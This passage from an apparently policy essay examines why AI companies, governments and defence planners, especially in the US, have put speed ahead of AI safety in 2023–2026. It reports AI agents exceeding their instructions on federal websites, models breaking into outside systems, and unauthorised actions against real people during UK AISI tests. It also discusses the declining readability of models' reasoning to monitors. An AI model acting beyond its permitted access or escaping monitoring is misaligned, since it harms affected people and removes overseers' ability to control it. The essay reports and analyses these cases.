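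This case fits the race model best. The new policy still allowed for a delay if Anthropic believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. In the model, too, a leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows. However, Anthropic's explanation of its own behaviour is not independent evidence. It is more comfortable to blame competitors than to admit that a promise was too expensive, and a company with no rivals might also have struggled to meet the strictest requirements.

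### The dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026, the press reported that OpenAI had fired three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, the company attributed the dismissals to a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Balesni believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests.

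Each of the three gave a more detailed account. Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, the non-profit that OpenAI had asked to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak said OpenAI told him, orally but not in writing, that it fired him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI told her it fired her for accessing an executive's email. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that the company had given her this access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

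Later reports gave more of the company's side. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reported that OpenAI suspected the three of leaking model designs to an outside expert. According to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026), the company reportedly checked their phones and found that they had set messages to disappear in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the research group Redwood Research. The three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company. Disappearing messages could have hidden leaks, but they are also a normal precaution for people who discuss sensitive work. Without the messages or OpenAI's evidence, outsiders cannot tell whose account is right.

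The dispute is still relevant to competition, because a company wants to keep its designs from rivals, while an outside safety researcher may need to know about them to judge whether they are dangerous. Clear rules can reduce this conflict, but according to the letter, OpenAI was still writing its rules during the investigation. Staff who don't know which conversations could get them fired will probably talk less to outside researchers, whatever the company intended.

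The letter also describes a race that was already under way. Researchers can catch some misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Korbak and colleagues warn that this method is becoming less reliable, and Korbak had been investigating such a decline in Astra-class models. The first company to use a more capable design whose reasoning nobody could read would gain an advantage, and its rivals would feel pressure to copy it. Balesni had been working on a joint commitment between companies to prevent this. The letter quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as wanting to prevent "a race into unmonitorable architectures". The company's leadership and the people it dismissed therefore agreed in public about the danger and the need for companies to act together.

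### How much does competition explain?

The most direct evidence of time pressure comes from a letter that 20 House Democrats sent to OpenAI on 29 October. Citing The New York Times, they wrote that months before the break-in at Hugging Face, two employees had warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast to ship the models on time. Constantin adds that OpenAI had not mentioned these warnings when it answered an earlier letter from the same group's leader. This is a third-hand account of a private conversation, but it describes the trade-off between speed and safety that the race model assumes.

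OpenAI's pauses are the best evidence that competition doesn't always make companies hold back on safety. When it slowed its training in August, OpenAI said its standards for monitoring and security had to stay ahead of the risks. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that it also shifted resources towards safety. Altman wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the company announced another halt on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. It promised to resume only when it was confident that it had additional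 safeguards.

The second pause lasted only 11 days, and training began again on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). That would mean OpenAI had stopped several days before it announced the pause. The company announced the restart three weeks later and said it had tightened security and barred the models from the internet, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The House Democrats apparently missed the news, since their letter asked OpenAI to keep the pause in place until there was independent oversight. If members of Congress could not tell whether the most closely watched company in the industry was training its models, rivals considering a joint pause would struggle to trust each other.

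These pauses show that competition does not always prevent companies from slowing down. They are still compatible with the race model, because a leader can use some of its lead for safety. For a company two months ahead, an 11-day pause would use up less than a fifth of its lead. OpenAI also bore some of the harm from the incidents itself, through hostile publicity and questions from legislators. If a company stopped for six months while its competitors overtook it, that would be much stronger evidence against the race model.

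Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in spring 2022. It used Claude for safety research before offering it to the public, partly because it did not want to speed up progress in AI. Anthropic gave up a chance to be first, which a company that cared only about winning would not have done. But its restraint did not prevent the race, because OpenAI released a similar product, ChatGPT, that November. Claude came out the following March.

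Competition alone also makes it hard to explain why companies under similar pressure treat safety differently. Anthropic and xAI sell similar products in the same country, yet the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave Anthropic a C+ and xAI an F. The three companies with the best grades are also among those competing most closely for the lead. Some of the gap in grades may reflect money, because rich companies can more easily afford safety staff, and some reflects what each company publishes. Founders, staff and earlier promises evidently matter too.

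AI researchers also neglected safety in the 1960s, when they had generous funding and almost nothing to sell, so neglect does not require competition. The main effect of competition is probably to shorten the time a company is willing to wait after finding a problem. A frontier AI company can hire safety researchers, publish their work and pause for a fortnight without falling behind. A six-month pause would put it behind its competitors, and the largest problems may need at least that long.

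## Why have civilian governments kept AI safety at the margin?

Unlike an AI company, a government can make competing companies within its borders wait while a model is tested, though foreign companies might still gain from the delay. Since 2023, the governments of the United States and several European countries have moved towards stricter rules for AI and then backed away from them.

### Growth, expertise and timing

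Governments want the jobs, investment and tax revenue that AI may bring, and these are easier to show to voters than an accident that was prevented. For example, *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) recounts that France proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models. About 18 months later, in late 2023, France joined Germany and Italy in opposing such rules and argued that companies should regulate themselves.

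In the meantime, the French start-up Mistral had raised €105 million. Cédric O, one of its co-founders and a former digital minister under President Macron, warned that the cost of complying with the Act "could kill Mistral". His warning may not be why the government changed its position, since Macron had championed start-ups for years. But the change came a year before Donald Trump won his second term, so France was not simply following Washington.

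Governments also depend on companies for expertise. Most people who understand the most capable models work for the companies that build them, or could earn more there. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive both testified before Congress and warned of human extinction. Congress once had more advice of its own. Its Office of Technology Assessment, which was neither building nor buying President Reagan's missile shield, cast doubt on the system's software. Congress closed the office in 1995, long before legislators had to weigh competing claims about chatbots.

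Timing makes these problems worse. Under the Collingridge dilemma, a technology is easiest to steer before anyone knows its effects, and by the time the effects are clear, so many people depend on it that changing it is expensive. For example, a town can easily move a road that is still being planned, but nobody yet knows which junction will be dangerous. Twenty years later, crashes have revealed the worst junction, but it is surrounded by houses. The dilemma is only a tendency, however. Congress imposed safety standards on car makers in 1966, when Americans had relied on cars for decades.

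### From compulsory reports to voluntary reviews

President Biden tried to learn about powerful models early. The White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), signed that October, required companies to tell the Commerce Department what large models they were training or planned to train, how they protected them from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. Until officials had written guidance on testing, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on certain dangers, including helping people to make biological weapons, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and self-replication.

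Until officials chose better criteria, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, or more than 10²³ if they learned mainly from biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those too. A cluster just large enough to be covered would take about 12 days to perform 10²⁶ calculations at its theoretical maximum speed. The rule therefore affected almost only companies with enormous computing budgets.

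These reports were compulsory, but the rules did not let officials stop a release. The rules were also easy to abolish, because Biden had imposed them by executive order under an existing law, the Defense Production Act. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. His administration called the requirements "unnecessarily burdensome", according to the trade publication PPC Land (2026).

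The US government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (July 2025) set out the new approach. Officials wrote that AI was "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". They told agencies to find and repeal rules that hindered AI, and to consider a state's AI laws when deciding whether to give it AI-related funding. They also called for a review of the Federal Trade Commission's investigations under Biden, in case these burdened innovation too much.

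The plan still recommended safety research, through a programme led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on understanding AI systems, controlling them and making them robust. Officials acknowledged that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular answer, which makes it hard to use AI where lives are at stake. They valued this research largely because it would let the government use AI more widely. That is a sound reason to fund it, but it gives officials little help in deciding what to do when a safety problem calls for using AI less or releasing it later.

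In April 2026, Anthropic gave a limited group of partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that could find thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities. The model alarmed banks and governments, and the Trump administration began drafting an order on reviewing such models before release. The May draft gave the government up to 90 days to review a model, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House abruptly postponed the signing after inviting AI executives to it. PPC Land cites a consultant who attributes the delay to objections from industry figures, including David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had advised the White House on AI.

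On 2 June, Trump signed a version with a 30-day limit. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models qualify, using a classified test of hacking abilities. Developers may then give the government access to a qualifying model before they release it to other trusted partners. The order explicitly rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence or permit.

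PPC Land is only partly right to describe Trump's order as a voluntary version of almost exactly what he had abolished. Biden's order required companies to describe their models and tests, while Trump's lets them choose to give officials the model itself, which is much better evidence. But Trump's order covers hacking and not biological weapons, and a company that expects its model to do badly can decline. CGTN (2026) reported that Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, called the order a step in the right direction but wanted the government to have the power to block dangerous releases.

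The two orders fit the Collingridge dilemma well. In 2023, officials could make reporting compulsory, though they were relying largely on predictions. By 2026, a model's abilities had frightened them, but they asked for volunteers and cut the review period by two-thirds after the industry objected. The change of president explains some of the difference, so it is unclear from this comparison how much was due to the industry's growing power.

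### A rulebook the public cannot read

Officials had 60 days to work out the details of the voluntary reviews. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft of the framework and submitted edits in late July, according to a Politico report cited by Fortune (2026). On 3 August, the administration announced that it had finished the framework but did not disclose its contents. Officials discussed it with leading companies at the White House the next day and did not plan to publish it.

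Some of the rulebook's contents leaked. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that it covered closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that posed a national security risk, but didn't clearly define these terms. During a review, the company would keep the model in a high-security environment, log access to it and limit its employees' use of it. This could be a valuable precaution, because companies often use a model internally for some time before they sell it.

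The framework apparently leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These include the Chinese models that most worry US policymakers, although their developers probably would not have joined a voluntary American review anyway.

There is a reasonable argument for keeping the hacking tests secret, since a company that knew the questions could train its model to pass. That argument does not justify hiding which kinds of model the framework covers or who sees them early. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from the Office of Sen. Mark Warner, summarises a letter in which five Democratic senators complained about opaque standards. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who generally opposes heavy regulation, also objected, calling the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Thierer fears that a secret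 voluntary system will become compulsory in practice, while campaigners for stricter rules fear that it will not restrain anyone, and neither side can show that the other is wrong without the framework's text.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, after several companies had disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, they agreed to four layers of checks:

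- internal controls to monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use
- an internal team to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator to check the controls again
- an independent committee of the board to receive all the reports and make sure that the company acts on them

A company that did all this would be better run than some of the signatories were when the Future of Life Institute graded them in July. But the Accord has no enforcer and no penalty for companies that ignore it. The auditors report to the board, and none of the four layers gives them authority to delay a release.

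Trump called the Accord "morally binding". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The Accord leaves open whether its promises could later be turned into law.

| Measure | What it covers | What the government gets | Compulsory? |
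|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, October 2023 | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, or 10²³ for biological data | Reports on training, security and test results | Yes |
| Trump's order, June 2026 | Models that the NSA's director selects for their hacking abilities | Access to the model for up to 30 days | No |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | The signatories' most advanced models | No reports or access | No |

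Companies can honour a voluntary pledge and then let it lapse. At the Munich Security Conference in 2024, leading AI companies promised to limit the harm their products might do to elections. Kraus notes that many of them published progress updates, but that the pledge expired at the end of the year and nobody tried to replace it at the 2025 conference.

### Deadlock in Congress

On the day of the signing, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). A single objection can block a bill under this procedure, so nobody knows how the full Senate would have voted.

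Senate negotiators had drafted a stronger bill that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. It would also have overridden state AI laws. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by the end of September.

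Disagreement over state laws helps explain why a deal is hard. In July 2025, senators voted 99–1 to drop a proposal that would have stopped states from regulating AI, Biometric Update reported. The White House (2026) later sent Congress a legislative framework that would override state laws without creating a new regulator. To reach a deal, supporters of state laws would have to give up existing protections for federal ones that might be weaker, and opponents of regulation would have to accept a new federal power in exchange for removing state rules.

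Party politics made agreement even harder. Semafor reported in June that populist Republicans such as Josh Hawley were reluctant to give AI companies anything that looked like a victory. Many Democrats preferred to wait until after the November elections, when they might have more influence over the bill.

### What happened to CAISSI

The Commerce Department's AI testing centre has had three names in three years. The Biden administration launched it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In 2025, the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and asked it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Officials who were supposed to find faults in American models now also had to defend those models abroad. The centre became CAISSI in autumn 2026, after Trump ordered agencies to call AI "super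 intelligence".

The centre has also lost two directors. The administration hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. Since then, the head of the centre's parent institute has also served as its acting director. ABC News reported that members of Congress began asking in August why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed.

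In October, the administration planned to move three of CAISSI's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, who runs the science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where AI decisions were made.

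The more hopeful reading is that CAISSI will gain influence. It has a role in reviewing models before release, and a warning may well matter more if it comes from someone who works near the president's advisers. With $10 million a year and no permanent director, the centre had little power where it was.

But critics fear political control, and the timing gives some support to that fear. The Commerce Secretary had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre about six months before the October report, so White House officials were probably involved before Congress asked about the missing reports. This does not prove that they stopped the centre from publishing, since an office that keeps losing its director might publish less anyway. But the reports had not resumed despite closer ties to the White House. A published CAISSI finding that embarrassed one of the Accord's signatories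 would be good evidence for the hopeful reading.

### Britain, Europe and the summits

The international summits also moved away from safety. Britain held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and South Korea held another in Seoul the following year. When France hosted in February 2025, it called the event the AI Action Summit. Vice President JD Vance told the delegates that he was not there to talk about AI safety. The summit produced announcements of large investments, and the United States and Britain refused to sign its final statement.

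Whittlestone's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* suggests several reasons for the change, including new governments, more urgent priorities and a stronger sense of competition. The change spread beyond the summits. In 2023, the G7 group of rich democracies produced a code of conduct that recommended testing AI for biological threats. The G7's 2025 statement on AI does not contain the word "safety". This is only weak evidence of a change in policy, however, because governments can continue safety work without using the word.

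Britain has done roughly that. After the Paris summit, it replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the name of UK AISI, which announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Ministers kept delaying an AI law. But UK AISI still has about eight times CAISSI's budget and publishes awkward findings. In August 2026, it disclosed that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its own tests. The disclosure embarrassed the institute as well as the companies, because the institute had given the models internet access and turned off important safeguards. In the same month, Congress was asking why CAISSI had stopped publishing.

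The EU went further than either country by passing binding rules, but it has since softened or delayed some of them. In early 2025, the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on liability for harm caused by AI. The AI Act also sets duties for high-risk systems, which are those used where a failure could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The Commission's power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models still began in August 2026.

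The EU's legal powers did not give it easy access to the models. When the Commission wanted to examine Mythos, Anthropic reportedly said it needed the US government's permission to share the model. The two sides reached an agreement by June 2026, after weeks of talks. A regulator with strong laws may still have to negotiate with a foreign government before it can examine the leading models if companies in its jurisdiction build few of them.

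### Which parts of safety governments kept

Governments have mostly kept the parts of AI safety that resemble national security and cut back on work on everyday harms. UK AISI stopped working on bias but kept testing for dangerous abilities. Trump's Action Plan recommended more research on biological and cyber threats, but also recommended removing misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's guidance on AI risk. The EU postponed rules for high-risk uses but went ahead with those for the most capable models.

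One reason is that arguments about security appeal even to officials who dislike regulation. Whittlestone points out that a government can justify monitoring AI as a way to spot new technologies or defend itself, whatever it thinks of AI safety. Another reason is partisan. Kraus writes that some Republicans regard "AI safety" as a euphemism for left-wing social policy. In April 2025, Cruz accused a non-profit of promoting "so-called 'safety' standards" that matched Biden-era censorship. Because the term has a broad meaning, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend, opponents in Washington could reject testing for biological weapons along with policies on misinformation.

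However, Congress did act on one everyday harm. In 2025, it passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours. The Senate passed it unanimously and the House by 409 votes to 2, and Cruz was one of its two sponsors. As with thalidomide, the harm had identifiable victims and a cause that was easy to understand. The law also put little burden on AI companies, because it did not delay any of their models.

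American states have also continued to pass AI laws. California alone passed 18, and Texas and Utah passed others. State legislators want investment too, so the desire for growth cannot fully explain the federal government's reluctance to regulate. But Jared Polis, the governor who signed Colorado's main AI law in 2024, later supported a federal ban on such state laws.

### The case for restraint

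People who oppose early rules have serious arguments. They fear that such rules will protect the largest companies, delay the benefits of AI and guard against the wrong dangers. In Paris, Vance argued that restricting AI would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations". Cruz has attacked proposals for AI standards and certification as a "busy-body bureaucracy" and "a wolf in sheep's clothing", according to IAPP.

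Large companies can cope with complicated rules more easily than small ones. If compliance costs $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $10 billion will barely notice, while a start-up might close. But the size of this effect depends on how the rule is written. Biden's reporting duty applied only above a very high computing threshold, so a small start-up would have had nothing to report.

Voluntary rules can entrench large companies too. Nolan reported that smaller developers feared customers would prefer "government-approved" models under the unpublished framework of August 2026, and some did not know whether they could submit theirs. Three of their largest competitors had edited the draft. A public rule with a clear threshold, even a compulsory one, would have been fairer to small companies.

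The argument about delay is strongest for products that could save lives. If an AI system helped doctors prevent 100 deaths a month, 300 people would die during a three-month review who could have been saved, so the review would need to prevent at least as much harm to be justified. Regulators ought to make that comparison, and a shorter review or an exemption might sometimes be right. But the Action Plan itself attributed slow adoption partly to distrust and "a lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards". Hospitals may therefore adopt AI sooner if someone they trust has tested it.

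Critics who worry that governments will regulate the wrong risks can point out that a computing threshold is a poor measure of danger, because a smaller model might be more harmful than a larger one. Biden's order let officials revise the threshold for this reason. In 2023, it also asked companies for test results on models' ability to find and exploit software vulnerabilities, the same ability that pushed Trump's administration to act in 2026. Officials did not have to predict the future exactly, because a misjudged duty to report information does much less harm than a misjudged technical standard with detailed requirements.

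Restraint is therefore easier to justify for elaborate rules, such as requiring every AI system to follow a fixed design, than for reporting and independent testing, but opponents have often rejected both kinds of measure. For example, one of the bills that Cruz criticised would have set up places to test AI and authorised the AI Safety Institute to develop standards.

Lobbying probably accounts for some of this. The companies had a say in the framework, and the review period shrank after the industry objected. But not all companies want weak rules. Anthropic has said the government should be able to block unsafe models under a fair process, and OpenAI has asked for more money for CAISI. Lobbyists also do not always succeed. Months of lobbying over a federal AI bill had produced no law by the end of September.

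Contact between companies and officials is also not in itself evidence of improper influence. A company might correct a technical error in a draft, or it might remove a test that its next model would fail. The administration could help outsiders tell which kind of edit a company made by publishing the companies' edits, with any sensitive details of the tests removed.

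## Why has defence planning put speed ahead of AI safety?

In January 2026, the US Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department that moving too slowly was more dangerous than "imperfect alignment". An AI system is aligned if it behaves as the people responsible for it intend. It would be reasonable to expect defence ministries to take AI safety especially seriously, because the parts of it that civilian governments mostly kept are those that resemble national security. Defence ministries also have long experience with dangerous machines. In the US Navy, a safety office can keep a new submarine from going to sea, and in 1968 the Pentagon set numerical limits on the risk of nuclear accidents.

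### The case for speed

In wartime, delay can kill. In February 2005, US Marines in Iraq asked for trucks that could survive roadside bombs. The Pentagon did not make these trucks its top purchasing priority until May 2007, and in the meantime bombs kept killing troops in weaker vehicles. An AI company that waits three months to fix a fault loses sales, but a defence ministry has to weigh the deaths the fault could cause against the soldiers who may die because of the wait.

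Suppose enemy drones kill four people a month at a base, and a new AI system would prevent half of those deaths. Delaying its use for six months of testing would then lead to 12 deaths that the system could have prevented. The delay is justified only if the tests prevent more than 12 deaths, for example by revealing that the system sometimes fires on friendly aircraft. A two-week test that found most of the same faults might be a better choice.

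Test results can also go out of date as the enemy adapts. If an enemy changes its drones every few weeks, a counter-drone system that passes its tests after six months may have passed against drones no longer in use. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force who refused to accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy" in the face of such a threat.

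Supporters of speed can add that a country with better weapons may deter a war that would kill far more people than any accident. The Biden administration shared the Trump administration's worry about competitors, and its *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024) warned that the United States could lose ground to them if it did not act with "responsible speed". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, some senior defence leaders have also said that the country might have to build lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do.

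Defence ministries also have less admirable reasons to hurry. They sensibly keep detailed test results secret because an enemy could use them to defeat a weapon, but this means few outsiders can point out a bad test. Officials can also count the systems they have delivered much more easily than the accidents they have prevented. Annett and Giordano report in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that Emil Michael, who runs research and engineering at the Pentagon, has stressed that the department has historically used too little AI. An official with that view will tend to count every new system as progress.

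The case for speed is very strong for a defensive weapon that troops need now, but much weaker for an office chatbot or a weapon nobody expects to use for years. It also depends on the weapon working. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three coalition airmen. Troops who distrust a system after an accident like that may switch it off, which would lose the benefit of early delivery.

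### The Pentagon's own safeguards

The United States does not ban autonomous weapons. Its main rule on them is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

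The directive also requires engineers to test a weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who takes countermeasures. A weapon that cannot finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended must stop or ask for instructions. Most new kinds of autonomous weapon need the approval of three senior officials before formal development begins, and again before troops receive them.

However, the deputy secretary can waive these senior reviews for urgent military need, and "appropriate" can mean almost anything. Human Rights Watch (2023) asked the Pentagon to limit the waivers and make the reviews transparent. It also pointed out that the directive does not apply to the Central Intelligence Agency, which has been actively involved in using armed drones.

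Software is a newer problem for weapons reviews. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that programs which combine sensor data, select targets and decide when to strike should themselves count as weapon systems. Under a narrower definition, officials could review a drone thoroughly but barely examine the program that selects its targets. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* likewise calls for the Pentagon to tighten its terms, because people use "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised" and "lethal autonomous" interchangeably.

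In February 2020, the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for all military AI, which was to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable", the principle closest to AI safety, means that people can detect unintended consequences and switch off a system that misbehaves. The Pentagon later wrote a plan for using AI responsibly. But the principles did not give anyone outside a project the authority to stop it.

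The most detailed rules, issued in October 2024, covered national security agencies as well as the armed forces. The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) barred agencies from using AI to track people solely for exercising their constitutional rights, or to remove people from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. They could use it to estimate civilian casualties before a strike only with rigorous testing and trained supervisors.

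Other uses, such as classifying someone as a suspected terrorist, counted as "high-impact". Before such a use, an agency had to assess the risks and test the system in a realistic setting. It was not allowed to use the system if the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the risks. Where practicable, someone who had not helped develop the system would evaluate it. Directive 3000.09 continued to govern weapons.

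The framework also let an agency's chief AI officer waive a requirement for up to a year, and renew the waiver, if following the requirement would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer had to tell the head of the agency and the president's national security adviser within three days, and agencies had to publish the number of waivers every year. This answered the argument from urgency well, because commanders could still move fast when they had to, and outsiders would notice if waivers became routine.

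President Trump rescinded the 2024 framework in June 2026. Agencies were supposed to start following its main requirements by April 2025. Directive 3000.09 applies until the Pentagon replaces it. Trump ordered an update by 3 September, and Just Security described it as pending in July. Hegseth did not revoke the 2020 principles in his January memorandum, but he ordered officials to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memorandum, which makes it harder to rely on any principle that would slow a project down.

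### Hegseth's strategy of January 2026

In the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), a memorandum dated 9 January, Hegseth described military AI as a race and wrote that "speed wins". His department has used that name alongside its legal name, the Department of Defense, since September 2025. Hegseth ordered seven projects to set the pace for everyone else. One would use AI agents to help with everything from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike, and another would turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". A third would give AI models to the department's three million military and civilian staff.

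Each project had to show something to its users within six months. Managers were to measure how quickly they put AI into use, how much people used it and how it affected missions. Future funding would depend mainly on usage and mission effect. Hegseth did not ask managers to count accidents or near misses. A project leader could therefore lose funding for being slow, but might keep it despite a fault that had not yet affected a mission.

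Hegseth also wanted the military to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying them. Thirty days may be enough to check a tool that drafts emails, but it is very little time to learn how a general-purpose model behaves when it helps to choose targets, and each new model would need its own testing.

Hegseth set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with the authority to waive any requirement that is not in a statute, and he made no exception for safety rules. Directive 3000.09 and the 2020 principles are department policies, so on paper the board could waive parts of them. Officials who refused a request for data had seven days to justify the refusal. This puts the burden of proof on the person who objects, which Barkett and colleagues describe as a sign of production pressure.

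Hegseth's instruction on testing is ambiguous. He wrote that the department must eliminate "blockers to" data sharing, contracting, and test and evaluation (independent trials of whether a system works safely and as intended), among other things. He might have meant that engineers wait too long for tests, which more testers and test ranges would help fix, or that the tests themselves are an obstacle. The sentence ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which favours the second reading. In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he gave a similar list that included test and evaluation and said "we are blowing up these barriers".

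Parts of the strategy could make AI safer. Hegseth wanted troops to try new systems early and report back within days, and they may well find faults in the field that a laboratory would miss. He also ordered better simulations. But early trials only help if somebody can withdraw a system that fails them, and the memorandum doesn't make anyone responsible for doing so.

### Fewer independent testers

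Seven months earlier, Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's independent testing office. Congress created the post of its head, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, in 1983 so that someone other than a weapon's developers would judge whether it worked in realistic combat conditions. The director reports to both Congress and the Defense Secretary.

In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46: 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. He also ended its contractor support. He said a review had found redundant functions not required by law, and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

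The Army, Navy and Air Force carry out most tests themselves, so cutting the office's staff from 94 to 46 did not halve the amount of military testing. The office approves plans for the most important tests and reports on the results. But it is the part of the system that does not answer to the people buying the weapon, and its staff also cover ships, aircraft and missiles. If the armed forces do replace their AI models every few months, the remaining staff will have far more to check than the original 94 had.

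By the four marks of a core priority, the office lost staff and money, and its checks became weaker as a result. Hegseth could point out that the office still exists and still reports to Congress, and he could argue that a smaller office might concentrate on the most dangerous systems. That plan would be reasonable if he had also reduced the number of systems to examine, but he did not.

### Trump's memorandum of June 2026

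On 5 June 2026, Trump set policy for all the national security agencies in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and told agencies to make the most advanced models widely available without delay. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes this as a decisive shift in priority from governance to speed.

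That description of the emphasis is right, but Trump took safety more seriously in this document than Hegseth had in January. He ordered agencies to ensure that their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and to prioritise research on these qualities. "Controllable" means that people can monitor and correct a system. Defence and intelligence officials had until early October to submit standard methods for testing AI. Trump also asked for a test range, if Congress would fund it, and a new AI governance policy to replace Biden's.

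EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) argues that the memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties. The memorandum prohibits unlawful surveillance, but Trump made commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance while also telling them to adopt AI faster. Biden's framework also left agencies largely to oversee themselves, but it required them to publish their waivers.

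Trump also ordered agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Soldiers would be in danger if a supplier switched off a system during an operation. But a company that finds a serious fault in its model may now have to wait for permission to fix it, so the rule could cause accidents if officials are slow to answer.

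### The dispute with Anthropic

By June, the Pentagon had been in a dispute with Anthropic, one of its AI suppliers, for months. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports, based on a later court opinion, that the company had relaxed its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

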